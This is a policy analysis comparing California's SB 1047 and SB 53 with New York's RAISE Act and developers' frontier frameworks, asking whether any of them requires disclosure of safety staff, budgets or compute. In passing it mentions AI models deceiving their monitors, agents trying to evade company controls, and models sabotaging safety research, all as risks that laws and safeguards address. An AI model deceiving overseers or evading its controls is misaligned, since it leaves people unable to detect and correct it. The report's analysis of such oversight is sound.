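The bill then became stricter for a while. At the 16 July hearing, Wiener agreed to committee amendments that added danger thresholds, a 24-hour rule for emergencies and a duty to disclose whether the developer could shut its models down. They also added a yearly independent audit, starting in 2030 to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow. The auditor would have checked whether the developer had substantially complied with its safety plan, with access to any material reasonably necessary to do so. Only a high-level summary would have gone to the attorney general. An auditor might well have seen staffing figures, but the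 amendment didn't require the report to include them.

The audit requirement lasted about six weeks. On 29 August the Assembly's Appropriations Committee considered 261 bills in one hearing. Its chair, Buffy Wicks, announced in one sentence that SB 53 would pass with the audit requirement removed and the revenue threshold raised from $100 million to $500 million. She gave no reason, according to the transcript in Digital Democracy's *Assembly Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2025).

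The legislature made those changes to the text on 2 September and rewrote much of the rest three days later. The bill then went back to the privacy committee, which approved it 12 to 1 on 11 September, according to the California State Assembly's *Senate Second Reading File* (2025). LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) gives the final votes as 59 to 7 in the Assembly on 12 September and 29 to 8 in the Senate the next day.

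Besides the changes to penalties and incident reports, these were the main differences between the July bill, as the committee amended it, and the law that Newsom signed:

| July 2025 | Enacted law |
|---|---|
| A safety and security protocol, described "in specific detail" | A frontier AI framework that describes how the developer "approaches" ten subjects |
| Yearly independent audits from 2030 | No audits |
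| Full duties for developers with revenue above $100 million | Full duties only above $500 million |
| Public assessments of risk from internal use | Confidential summaries for OES |
| Disclosure of outside assessors' access, independence and constraints | A summary of the extent of their involvement |
| The developer's reasons for releasing each model, and the limitations of its tests | No equivalent |
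| Disclosure of whether the developer can shut its models down | No equivalent |
| No exception to the ban on false statements | An exception for reasonable statements made in good faith |
| The attorney general could redefine which developers the law covers | The Department of Technology can only recommend changes |

Most of these changes reduced what outsiders would learn, but the September text was stronger in a few respects. It explicitly required developers to comply with their own frameworks, and it added the item on internal governance. It also gave some basic duties to frontier developers with revenue below $100 million, whom the July amendments had exempted completely.

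A late addition to SB 53 overrides any city or county rule adopted on or after January 1, 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco, for example, probably could not pass an ordinance requiring the AI companies based there to publish what they spend on preventing catastrophes.

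## What does New York's RAISE Act require, and where does it differ?

A company that complies with SB 53 will meet most of the requirements of the RAISE Act when the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York adds a shorter deadline for incident reports, higher fines for repeat violations, a new oversight office, and a registration filing and fee for the largest developers. None of these additions expressly requires a developer to disclose what it spends on safety. The bill's first draft would have required developers to report the cost of the computing they used for training, but the version that passed does not.

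### The bill that passed in June 2025

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores sponsored the act. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), Bores released a memo with the first draft listing four things AI laboratories should do: have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. The bill that both houses passed on 12 June 2025 kept only the safety plan and incident disclosure from that list. It also included a ban on deploying dangerous models.

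As passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) covered "large developers", meaning companies that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train such models. A full-size model counted as a frontier model only if its computing cost more than $100 million, so any company that had trained one met the test. The total mattered for companies that made only distilled models, which are smaller models trained with the help of a larger one. These counted if the computing cost more than $5 million each. A company that had distilled ten frontier models at $9 million each would not have been covered, but it would have been after distilling two more at the same cost.

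As under SB 1047, the developer made this calculation itself from cloud prices and did not have to report the result. The calculation covered only each model's final training run, so it excluded failed runs, experiments, salaries and safety research.

Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to implement a safety and security protocol and publish it with any appropriate redactions. The protocol had to describe the developer's protections against critical harm, its cybersecurity and, in detail, its testing procedure. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, caused by an unconventional weapon or by a model acting on its own in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The developer also had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. State officials could see the protocol on request, with only the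 redactions that federal law required.

Like SB 1047, the bill made developers put senior personnel in charge of compliance without setting their number, hours or budget.

The bill would have barred a large developer from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It did not define "unreasonable", so developers would have made the first judgment and courts might have reviewed it later. "Deploy" included most uses inside the company, except developing the model and evaluating models. The ban would therefore have applied to a dangerous model that only the company's own engineers used to write software.

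Developers had 72 hours to report a safety incident, which the bill defined much as SB 1047 did. The attorney general could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for a later one, and could ask a court to order a developer to comply.

### Audits, whistleblowers and a compute figure

The June text was the third version of the bill. Gounardes introduced the first, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), on 27 March.

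| | March 2025 draft | Middle version | Passed in June 2025 | Law from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Report of training compute cost | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ban on deploying a model that poses unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximum fine, first and later violations | 5% and 15% of training compute cost | $10 million and $30 million | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million and $3 million |

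The audit would have started as soon as the law took effect. The audit provision borrowed SB 1047's wording on the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel", so an auditor might have looked at staffing to the same limited extent as under SB 1047. Bores consulted large AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, while redrafting the bill. He said the audits were removed because the industry refused to accept them, according to TechCrunch's *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores*.

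The whistleblower section would have protected employees, contractors, unpaid advisers and corporate officers who reported an unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm, even if the company had broken no law. Bores said his office thought New York's labor law already covered "most (if not all)" of this conduct. That is plausible for ordinary employees, since the state's general whistleblower law protects people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, but less convincing for unpaid advisers. MultiState notes that most of the major developers are in California, where SB 53 has its own protections.

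Neither provision was in the bill that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, so the March 2026 amendment can't have removed them. *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley, incorrectly attributes their removal to that amendment.

The March draft also required each large developer to tell the attorney general every year how much it had spent in total on computing to train its frontier models. This figure determined the maximum fine. A developer that reported $100 million could be fined up to $5 million for a first violation, and one that reported $2 billion could be fined up to $100 million. The middle version, which the New York State Senate published as S. 6953-A, switched to fixed maximums and dropped the report, probably because the figure was no longer needed. The switch lowered the maximum fine for any developer that had spent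 more than $200 million.

This was the only spending figure that any version of the RAISE Act expressly required. It would have shown how much a company spent on training its models, but not how much of its computing went to safety.

### How the governor rewrote the bill

New York's legislative calendar gave Governor Hochul a strong position in the negotiations, and she waited until December. Andrews explains in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the time limit for a decision starts only when the governor asks for the bill, and that a bill she has not acted on by the end of the year dies.

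Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that Governor Hochul's opening offer to lawmakers crossed out the RAISE Act's original text and substituted a nearly verbatim copy of California's SB 53. According to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), she treated this as her best offer, the sponsors could not accept it, and the two sides seemed to be at a stalemate.

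They agreed to use California's text as a base and strengthen it in a few places. The sponsors won back the 72-hour deadline and got the new office, but gave up the ban on deploying dangerous models and the coverage test based on training costs. In *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, Berman and Oberfield (2025) add that Hochul pushed hard for lower fines, while strong efforts to extend the reporting deadline to 15 days failed.

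In her approval memorandum, Hochul objected that the June bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Her objection was fair, because the bill depended on undefined words such as "appropriate" and "unreasonable". But the rewrite mostly solved this by removing the standards, when it could have made them more precise.

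The new coverage test also changed which companies face the heavier duties. The June bill would have applied in full to a start-up that had raised $2 billion, spent $300 million on a training run above 10^26 operations, and earned $50 million in revenue. The final law exempts such a company from the framework requirement and the fines because its revenue is low. City & State New York notes that the original test would also have covered companies in countries such as China, where company revenues are generally lower.

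The final law covers some companies that the June bill would have exempted, such as a corporation with billions in revenue that spent $60 million training a model above the compute threshold.

### Faster incident reports

The final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's four kinds of critical safety incident but gives developers 72 hours to report them. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or earlier if it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. California allows 15 days from discovery.

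Suppose a developer finds strong evidence in its logs on 1 March that a model has deceived its monitors in a dangerous way, and investigators confirm it on 10 March. New York would require a report by 4 March if the logs were enough to support a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. California would require one by 25 March, assuming a company "discovers" an incident when it confirms it.

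The final law kept the June bill's reporting deadline but narrowed its definition of an incident. The June bill covered the theft of a model's weights if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The final law, like California's, covers theft only if it results in death or injury. Developers will therefore have to report incidents to New York sooner than to California, but they will report fewer than the legislature originally intended.

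### A small change in the wording of frameworks

New York and California require frontier AI frameworks to cover the same ten subjects. New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, while California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, thinks the change of verb may make no practical difference, although it could modestly suggest that New York expects more evidence of implementation.

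The words "in detail", which she does not discuss, may matter more. A developer could plausibly satisfy California with a couple of sentences on how it uses outside testers, but New York's attorney general could argue that the same sentences did not comply with New York's law. Most developers will probably publish one framework for both states, so New York's stricter wording could also improve what readers in California see.

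### The new oversight office

In California, incident reports go to the state's disaster-response agency. New York will have a dedicated office in the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which regulates the state's banks and insurers. Cooley describes DFS as an active regulator with experience handling cyberattack reports.

The office will receive incident reports and the confidential summaries of risks from models that companies use internally. It can also write rules, and California's OES has no comparable general power. From January 2028 it must publish a yearly report with anonymized information about incidents, anything else it considers relevant to frontier model safety, and any changes it recommends to the law.

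New York has more control than California over the internal-use summaries. A developer needs the office's agreement to depart from the three-month schedule, whereas California requires no such agreement. The office may also pass the summaries to other government bodies, which SB 53 does not explicitly permit.

The summaries are supposed to be exempt from public records requests, but the exemption appears to cite the wrong section of the act. It refers to assessments submitted under section 1421, while the duty to submit them is in section 1422. A court would probably follow the legislature's obvious intention, especially since the act elsewhere calls the submissions confidential.

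### What the disclosure statement contains

A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a current disclosure statement with the office. Section 1428 lists the contents:

- The developer's identity and every name under which it does business.
- The address of its principal place of business and of each office in New York.
- Its owners. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, it must list everyone who owns at least 5% of the developer, and everyone who formerly held such a stake in the past five years. If the parent is publicly traded, it must list only those who own 50% or more.
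- The names and contact details of three people who will answer questions from the government.

A public company with widely held shares might therefore have no owners to list. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model's ownership changes or the information changes materially. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed.

No item on this list is a financial, staffing or computing figure. The developer does not have to state its revenue, although revenue determines whether it counts as a large frontier developer. The ownership list must include names but not the value of each stake. The three contacts are there to receive inquiries, so their number does not indicate how many people work on safety.

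The section also requires the statement to contain "all the information required by the office", which the law firm Davis Polk (2026) reads as letting DFS require additional information. A company that files late or fails to correct false information faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year.

### Who pays for the office

Large frontier developers must also cover the office's costs. The RAISE Act requires DFS to charge them "in pro rata shares" for all the direct and indirect costs of administering the law. SB 53 has no such fee, though the February 2024 draft of SB 1047 had a similar arrangement for its Frontier Model Division.

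The act does not give a formula for these shares. If the office costs $6 million a year and three developers are registered, DFS could charge each of them $2 million, needing to know only the number of developers. If it instead divided the bill in proportion to revenue, developers with revenues of $1 billion, $4 billion and $25 billion would owe $200,000, $800,000 and $5 million, and DFS would need to know those revenues. If it divided the bill by training compute, it would need to know how much compute each developer used.

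The statute does not require developers to supply any of these figures. If DFS requested one for this purpose, it would use the figure to divide a bill among developers by company size. A developer with a large safety team would pay the same share as an equally large developer with no safety team.

### Penalties

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. As in California, only large frontier developers can be penalized, and for the same kinds of violation. A company that committed four violations could face up to $10 million in New York and $4 million in California. The June bill would have allowed $100 million for the same four violations.

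The final text also omits the June bill's provision for court orders, although Gluck lists them as a remedy. The attorney general might still be able to seek a court order under the state's general law against repeated illegality in business, since the RAISE Act does not limit remedies under other laws.

DFS can impose penalties only for violations involving the disclosure statement and the fee. If a developer hides an incident or ignores its own framework, the office would have to refer the matter to the attorney general.

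### What the sponsors, the governor and industry said

Hochul presented the law's similarity to California's as an achievement. In a statement quoted by Andrews, she said the law created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" while the federal government lagged.

Much of the industry agreed. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said his company still preferred a single federal standard, but called the combination of New York and California "a big step in the right direction". Anthropic also expressed support. The New York industry group Tech:NYC welcomed the alignment as a way to reduce "patchwork policy" in its *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025). Leading the Future, a political committee that had already promised to oppose Bores's campaign for Congress, had called an earlier version of the bill an example of "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic" state laws.

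Gounardes, one of the act's sponsors, told City & State New York that they had passed "the strongest law in the country", and Bores, another sponsor, said they had proved that SB 53 "is not the ceiling on AI safety". Gounardes's claim was fair for incident deadlines, fines and the regulator's powers, but New York's law lacks the dedicated whistleblower protections in California's.

Gounardes soon tried to go further. In May 2026 he introduced S. 10456, also titled *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which would require the office to set minimum standards for frontier AI frameworks by July 2028 that prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". S. 10456 would use this test to decide whether a developer's written framework was good enough, whereas the June 2025 bill had used a similar test to decide whether the developer could deploy a model.

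## How close does any of these texts come to asking about money, staff or computing power?

None of the four main texts requires a developer to report how much money, staff or computing power it devotes to safety. SB 1047 came closest, mainly because it was the only one with an audit.

| | SB 1047 as enrolled (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) | RAISE as passed in June 2025 (replaced) | RAISE as amended (from 2027) |
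|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published framework | Yes, called a protocol | Yes | Yes, called a protocol | Yes, "in detail" |
| Governance description | Partly: how the developer will meet its duties | Yes | No | Yes, "in detail" |
| Named responsible person | Senior personnel, and an officer who signs a yearly statement | No | Senior personnel | No, only contacts for inquiries |
| Audit | Every year | No | No | No |
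| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Internal-use reports | No | Every three months, confidential | No | Every three months, confidential |
| Safety budget | No | No | No | No |
| Safety headcount | No | No | No | No |
| Safety compute | No | No | No | No |

The third column uses the text in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025). Both houses passed the Senate's copy of that text on 12 June 2025, according to the bill history in Plural Policy's *S 6953* (2025).

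The two texts that were vetoed or replaced would have required developers to put senior people in charge of compliance, while the two enacted laws require developers to describe their governance. The older approach is probably more useful for learning about resources, because a regulator can ask the responsible executive whether she has enough staff. But the public might not have learned who she was, since the June 2025 bill let developers redact their protocols to protect employees' privacy.

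Both enacted laws also include a finding that safety depends partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". This is the closest either law comes to a principle that a developer's effort should match the danger, but as a finding it creates no duty.

### Numbers that decide who is covered

All four texts use thresholds for training compute, training cost or revenue to determine whether a developer has duties under the law. The developer doesn't have to report the figure itself, so outsiders learn at most which side of the threshold it is on. For example, New York will publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements. A reader can infer that each company on the list had revenue above $500 million, but not whether it had $600 million or $60 billion.

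A disclosure requirement would make the developer report the figure itself to a regulator or the public. If the developer had to report every quarter what share of its research computing went to safety, a fall from 4% to 2% would appear in the next filing. That fall would not affect any of the triggers, because they measure the size of a training run or of the whole company.

Requiring developers to disclose the training compute and revenue figures that trigger these laws would not show how much they devote to safety. Suppose two developers each train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and have $5 billion in revenue. They would disclose the same figures even if one used 2% of its research computing for safety and the other used 20%.

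Training a model to refuse dangerous requests counts toward the computing threshold for a frontier model, because SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in training compute. If a developer used 9.8 × 10^25 operations to build a model and another 3 × 10^24 to teach it to refuse, the total would be just over 10^26, and the model would qualify as a frontier model only because of the safety training. Tests of the finished model and research on how models work don't count. Even if a developer published its total, outsiders couldn't tell how much of it was for safety.

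SB 53 mentions developers' resources once. The California Legislature told the Department of Technology, in its yearly review of the law's definitions, to make sure that "large frontier developer" applies to "well-resourced" companies. The department must also aim for definitions that people outside the company can verify, which could eventually lead lawmakers to require developers to publish their revenue or training compute. Those figures would help the state work out which companies the law covers, but they wouldn't show how a company divides its resources.

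A law can also set a standard for safety resources without requiring anyone to publish a figure. Companies can sign the European Union's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must give the people responsible for managing the most serious risks appropriate staff, money and computing power, according to a summary by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. None of the four American texts has an equivalent requirement.

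### A developer halves its safety team

The four texts can be compared using a hypothetical company that all of them would cover, assuming that SB 1047 and the June 2025 version of the RAISE Act had also become law. On 1 March 2027, the company cuts its safety team from 120 people to 60 and gives its product teams the computing power that the 60 people it cut had been using. It keeps its published procedures, under which qualified staff test every new model for dangerous capabilities before release. The remaining staff still do this, but with less time for each test.

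The company probably would not have to update its framework or protocol under any of the four texts. SB 1047, SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act give a developer 30 days to publish a material change to the document, and the June 2025 bill required publication of such a change without setting a deadline. But this company has not changed the document, only its staffing. All four also require a yearly review, which the company could complete by deciding that the wording was still accurate.

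If the framework had said that at least 100 people worked on safety, the company would have to remove that sentence or break its own framework. If it removed the sentence on the day of the cut, both enacted laws would require it to publish the new version and a justification by 31 March. The public might therefore learn of the cut within a month, but without that sentence, which the company was free to leave out, it might never find out. New York's requirement to describe governance "in detail" makes such a sentence slightly more likely, but a company could write several pages about committees and approvals without giving a number.

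Suppose the company releases its next model in June. Both enacted laws would require a transparency report that summarizes its risk assessments. If the smaller team had dropped some tests, a careful reader might notice by comparing this report with the previous one, but would not know the reason. If the company hired outside testers to fill the gap, it would have to report more third-party involvement, which would look like an improvement.

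The two older texts required developers to keep detailed test records, but not to publish them or produce this kind of report. Those records might show that the team had run fewer tests, but not necessarily that it had fewer people.

### What the company would tell the state

Among the regular filings required by the enacted laws, the internal-use summaries are the most promising place to look for information about money, staff or computing power. If the company had assessed the risks of using its models internally, it would have to send California and New York a summary by 1 June at the latest, on the standard three-month schedule.

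Whether the summary mentioned the cut would depend on what the departed staff had done. Suppose 20 of them had reviewed what AI agents did while writing the company's software, looking for attempts to evade its controls. With fewer reviewers, the company would be more likely to miss an attempt, so a competent assessment should discuss the change. If the 60 had instead studied how to make future models safer, the assessment could reasonably leave them out. Neither law specifies what a summary must contain, so even in the first case the company could say that its monitoring remained adequate without mentioning the loss of 20 reviewers.

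The public would not see the summary in either state. But in New York, the new office in the Department of Financial Services must consider passing it to the attorney general, who has the power to sue.

SB 1047 did not require an internal-use summary, but its yearly compliance statement might have worked in a similar way. In that statement, a senior officer would have had to assess the risk that the safety protocol would be insufficient. The company would have had to send the attorney general a statement within 30 days of first releasing the June model, or sooner if it had already started using the model internally. An officer who thought the smaller team could no longer carry out the protocol properly should have said so. But the officer might well have approved the cut, and would then have had a strong incentive to conclude that the protocol was still sufficient.

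This statement might also have reached the public. The California Legislature expressly exempted the protocol and the audit report from the state's Public Records Act, but the section on compliance statements contains no such exemption. A journalist could perhaps have requested a compliance statement, although the act's general exemptions might have blocked the request.

Incident reports would be less useful. All four texts require a report only after something has gone wrong, and none requires the developer to say how many people were monitoring the model. A smaller team may also detect fewer incidents and detect them later. Since the deadlines depend on when the developer discovers an incident or learns enough to suspect one, the company might then report fewer incidents, and report them later, without missing a deadline. Its record could therefore seem better after the cut.

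### What an auditor might notice

Only SB 1047 would have required an independent audit of the company every year. If the previous audit had ended in January 2027, the next might have ended in January 2028, ten months after the cut. An auditor with both years' records could have seen that the executive in charge of compliance had lost half her staff, and would have had good reason to mention it because the bill required an assessment of her "empowerment."

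Even then, the company might have passed the audit because the remaining staff still followed the protocol, and it might have redacted any passage about staffing before publishing the report.

Illinois enacted a similar law in July 2026. From 2028, it will require yearly independent audits to check whether developers followed their procedures and to assess their internal controls. The law does not appear to require developers to report the resources they devote to safety, since neither METR's summary nor the official summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists such a duty.

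### What employees could report

The state would probably first hear about the cut from an employee. Sixty people have just lost their jobs or moved to other work, and another 60 have more to do. One of them could contact the attorney general within days.

SB 53 would protect some of these people. A member of the team that tests models for their ability to help build biological weapons would probably be a "covered employee", because the job involves managing the risk of a critical safety incident. Someone who studied long-term safety problems might not be covered, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for AI company staff, explains that this law protects reports of legal violations, but the cut alone does not violate SB 53.

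A covered employee who complains about understaffing would need to point to a specific danger, such as the coming release of a model that nobody has had time to test for biological risks. A severance agreement that tried to prevent such a report would probably be unlawful.

The complaint would be exempt from public records requests. But SB 53 requires the attorney general to send the legislature and governor a yearly report with anonymized, aggregated information about what covered employees have reported. The complaint might appear there in early 2028 as part of a total, without the company's name.

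SB 1047 offered broader protection. It covered employees, contractors, unpaid safety advisers and corporate officers who had reasonable cause to believe that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the company had broken no law. They could report to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner, and either official could publish the complaint, with confidential and dangerous details redacted, if doing so would serve the public interest. This was probably the fastest official way for the public to learn of the cut under any of the four texts, perhaps within weeks. It still required an employee willing to complain and an official willing to publish.

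Under either version of the RAISE Act, an employee in New York would have to rely on the state's general labor law for protection.

### When an attorney general could investigate

An attorney general investigating a company could presumably demand its staffing and computing records. But it would be hard to find a reason to investigate, because none of the four texts prohibits having a small safety team.

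The older texts at least made the size of the team relevant. SB 1047 required reasonable care, and the June 2025 bill required "appropriate safeguards" and banned the deployment of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If the company released a dangerous model in June, either state's lawyers could argue that 60 people had not had enough time to test it. Lawmakers dropped these standards from the two enacted laws, and so removed the best legal reason to ask about resources. An attorney general would generally have to suspect that the company had broken its own framework, failed to file something or made a false statement.

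The company might itself give the attorney general a reason to investigate. If its chief executive told a reporter in April that the company had "as many people as ever" working to prevent catastrophic misuse of its models, the attorney general could investigate this as a false statement under either enacted law. If the chief executive said nothing, there would be no statement to investigate. The central question in an investigation would be how many staff the company had on that work, and the public might see the figures if the case went to court, possibly a year or more after the cut.

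New York's June 2025 bill went slightly further by also banning knowing and materially misleading "omissions" in or about the documents it required. If a company had removed half the people who carried out its protocol but left the protocol online unchanged, the state's attorney general could have argued that the company had misled the public. The company would have had a good answer, because the protocol was still accurate and the bill did not require the protocol to mention staffing. The March 2026 amendment dropped the word "omissions", so the attorney general would now have to find something misleading in what the company did say.

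## What have developers' own documents revealed about safety resources?

SB 53 lets developers publish figures it doesn't require. In their published frameworks, the leading companies mostly explain who makes safety decisions. They give little indication of how many people work on safety or how much computing power those people get.

### Roles and committees

Anthropic published its plan for complying with SB 53, the Frontier Compliance Framework, on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before the law took effect. It was the first major developer to do so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic's announcement said the framework explains how the company assesses and limits the risks of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control. The framework also covers how Anthropic protects model weights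 and responds to incidents. Anthropic's summary doesn't mention staff, budgets or computing power.

Anthropic also keeps an older policy that it wrote for its own purposes, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026, has a section on governance and another on the outside reviewers of the company's risk reports, including how it selects them and when they get access.

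An earlier version of that policy, version 2.0 from October 2024, came closer to giving a figure for resources. In it, Anthropic wrote that it expected its security standard for more dangerous models to take roughly 5–10% of its employees. The percentage covered people who protect models from theft and similar attacks, not safety staff in general. It was also a forecast, and Anthropic did not promise to employ that many people. The same version made one senior official responsible for overseeing the policy, including whether it had enough resources.

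Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for the most capable models. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. Readers can learn from this structure that executives can overrule the safety advisers, but not how large the testing team is.

On 28 May 2026, almost five months after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI published a second document, which it says explains how its practices align with the new laws in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the document makes a subsidiary, OpenAI OpCo, responsible for compliance in California. The head of safety systems, the chief information security officer and the general counsel can propose changes to the document,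 which the company reassesses at least once a year.

Google, Meta and xAI took a similar approach in their 2025 frameworks, published before SB 53 applied. Google DeepMind named the internal councils that review its plans when a model nears a danger threshold. Meta left release decisions to senior managers, and xAI said it would assign "risk owners".

Regulators in Brussels may learn more than the public does. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the safety chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice, while Meta has declined. According to METR, signatories must give the European AI Office a framework that explains, among other things, how they allocate responsibility for risk internally. They have to publish only a summary, and only if doing so helps to assess or reduce the risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* from May also serves as this public summary. Because the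 Code also requires adequate staff, money and computing power for risk management, the AI Office, unlike California's officials, has a clear reason to ask about them.

### Which document is binding?

Anthropic and OpenAI each now have one document that they wrote for compliance and another that sets out their own policy. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its frontier AI framework, but not everything else it publishes.

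Suppose OpenAI promised in its Preparedness Framework that at least 100 people would work on testing for dangerous capabilities, but later employed only 60. It could argue that the promise was voluntary, because it describes that document as including practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". The state could reply that the two documents are both part of OpenAI's framework, because OpenAI says they "together describe OpenAI's practices". A court could reasonably accept either argument. A developer that wanted to publish a staffing target at the lowest legal risk would therefore put it in the voluntary document and say clearly that the document is not its SB 53 framework.

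### A dispute over OpenAI's wording

In February 2026, before OpenAI had published the second document, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused the company of breaking SB 53, as Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. Its framework called for special safeguards to stop models with that rating from deceiving their developer or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

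OpenAI answered that a model needed these safeguards only if it could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report released with the model. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for this ability and relied on proxies. Nathan Calvin, who wrote the overview of SB 1047's August amendments and now works for the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

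OpenAI's timing weakens its case, because a framework does little to constrain a release if the company can wait until that day to explain what the framework means. The Midas Project similarly argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any confusion before the release. SB 53's good-faith exception wouldn't help OpenAI, because it covers statements and not failures to follow a framework. OpenAI would have to persuade a court that its reading of the framework was right.

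The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would not confirm or deny an investigation.

### What OpenAI's 20% pledge would mean today

OpenAI made its best-known promise about safety resources in a blog post on 5 July 2023. It announced a new team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date to the effort over the next four years. In May 2024 *Fortune* reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it had never come close to receiving that share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Jan Leike, who had just resigned as the team's co-leader, wrote publicly that it had sometimes struggled for computing power. OpenAI disbanded the team the same month.

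SB 53 did not exist then and doesn't apply to a promise made in 2023. But the pledge is a good test of the law, partly because it is hard to say exactly what OpenAI promised. Suppose a company had secured 100,000 chips in July 2023 and its fleet tripled every year. Over four years it would have 4 million chip-years of computing (one chip-year is one chip running for a year). The same pledge could then mean very different amounts:

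| Reading of the pledge | Chip-years for safety | Share of the four-year total |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of one year's output from the 2023 chips, spread over four years | 20,000 | 0.5% |
| A fifth of the 2023 chips, for all four years | 80,000 | 2% |
| A fifth of all the company's chips, including later ones | 800,000 | 20% |

The middle reading seems the most natural. The last is the most impressive, but it conflicts with OpenAI's wording, which limited the pledge to computing the company had already secured. A company growing this fast could therefore keep its promise in full while giving safety about one-fiftieth of its computing.

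If a developer wrote the pledge into its framework today, it would be legally required to keep it, but the state would struggle to prove a violation early. On the middle reading, a company that provided nothing for three years could catch up in the fourth by assigning 80,000 of its 2.7 million chips, or about 3%. Reports after ten months that the team was short of chips would be evidence of a problem but wouldn't prove that the company had broken the pledge. A commitment to provide a stated number of chip-hours every quarter would be much easier to enforce.

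The developer could also drop the pledge, but it would have to publish the change, so the public would at least learn about it from the company instead of anonymous sources. That disclosure may be the main practical benefit of putting such a promise in a framework, because the fine is small. If each chip costs $2 an hour to run, 20,000 chips cost $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year, and the maximum penalty for one violation would cover 25 hours.

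The same pledge in a blog post would probably not create a duty to comply. The state would have to rely on SB 53's ban on false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A claim under that ban should succeed if the company never intended to provide the chips, or if it later said it was on track when it wasn't. The claim would probably fail if the company meant the pledge but later changed its mind. The Unfair Competition Law, California's general consumer protection statute, also bans business practices that are likely to deceive the public, and an attorney general could try to use it against a company that quietly abandoned a promise.

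Wording the pledge as an aim would protect the company further. If it wrote that it "aims to devote" 20% of its computing to safety but devoted only 4%, the shortfall alone would not show that the statement was false. The state would need evidence, such as internal emails or budgets, that the company had never tried to reach the target. This would be true even if the aim appeared in the framework, although a company that took no steps towards it might struggle to claim it had followed the framework.

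A report of past spending is different because it is already true or false when the company publishes it. One example is Anthropic's estimate that safety used about 6% of its research computing in one week of July 2026. If Anthropic knew the true figure was 1%, it could face a claim that it had misled the public, provided that the safety work concerned catastrophic risk. But Anthropic has not promised to keep the share at 6%, and it could cut the share to 3% next year without breaking any law.

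The attorney general can also negotiate binding promises. He cleared OpenAI's corporate restructuring in 2025 after signing an agreement that included security commitments, among them an internal committee to review the safety of each model. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) describes the agreement, relaying a Politico report. A computing pledge in such an agreement would probably be stronger than one in a framework, since the company presumably could not rewrite it alone.

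### Why a company would leave the numbers out

A developer gains no legal credit for including a number in its framework, and a staffing figure would only give the state something to measure the developer against. Even a company strongly committed to safety might miss its targets because staff leave, budgets change and chips arrive late. The argument over GPT-5.3-Codex probably made vague wording more attractive, because OpenAI got into trouble over a trigger specific enough for outsiders to check.

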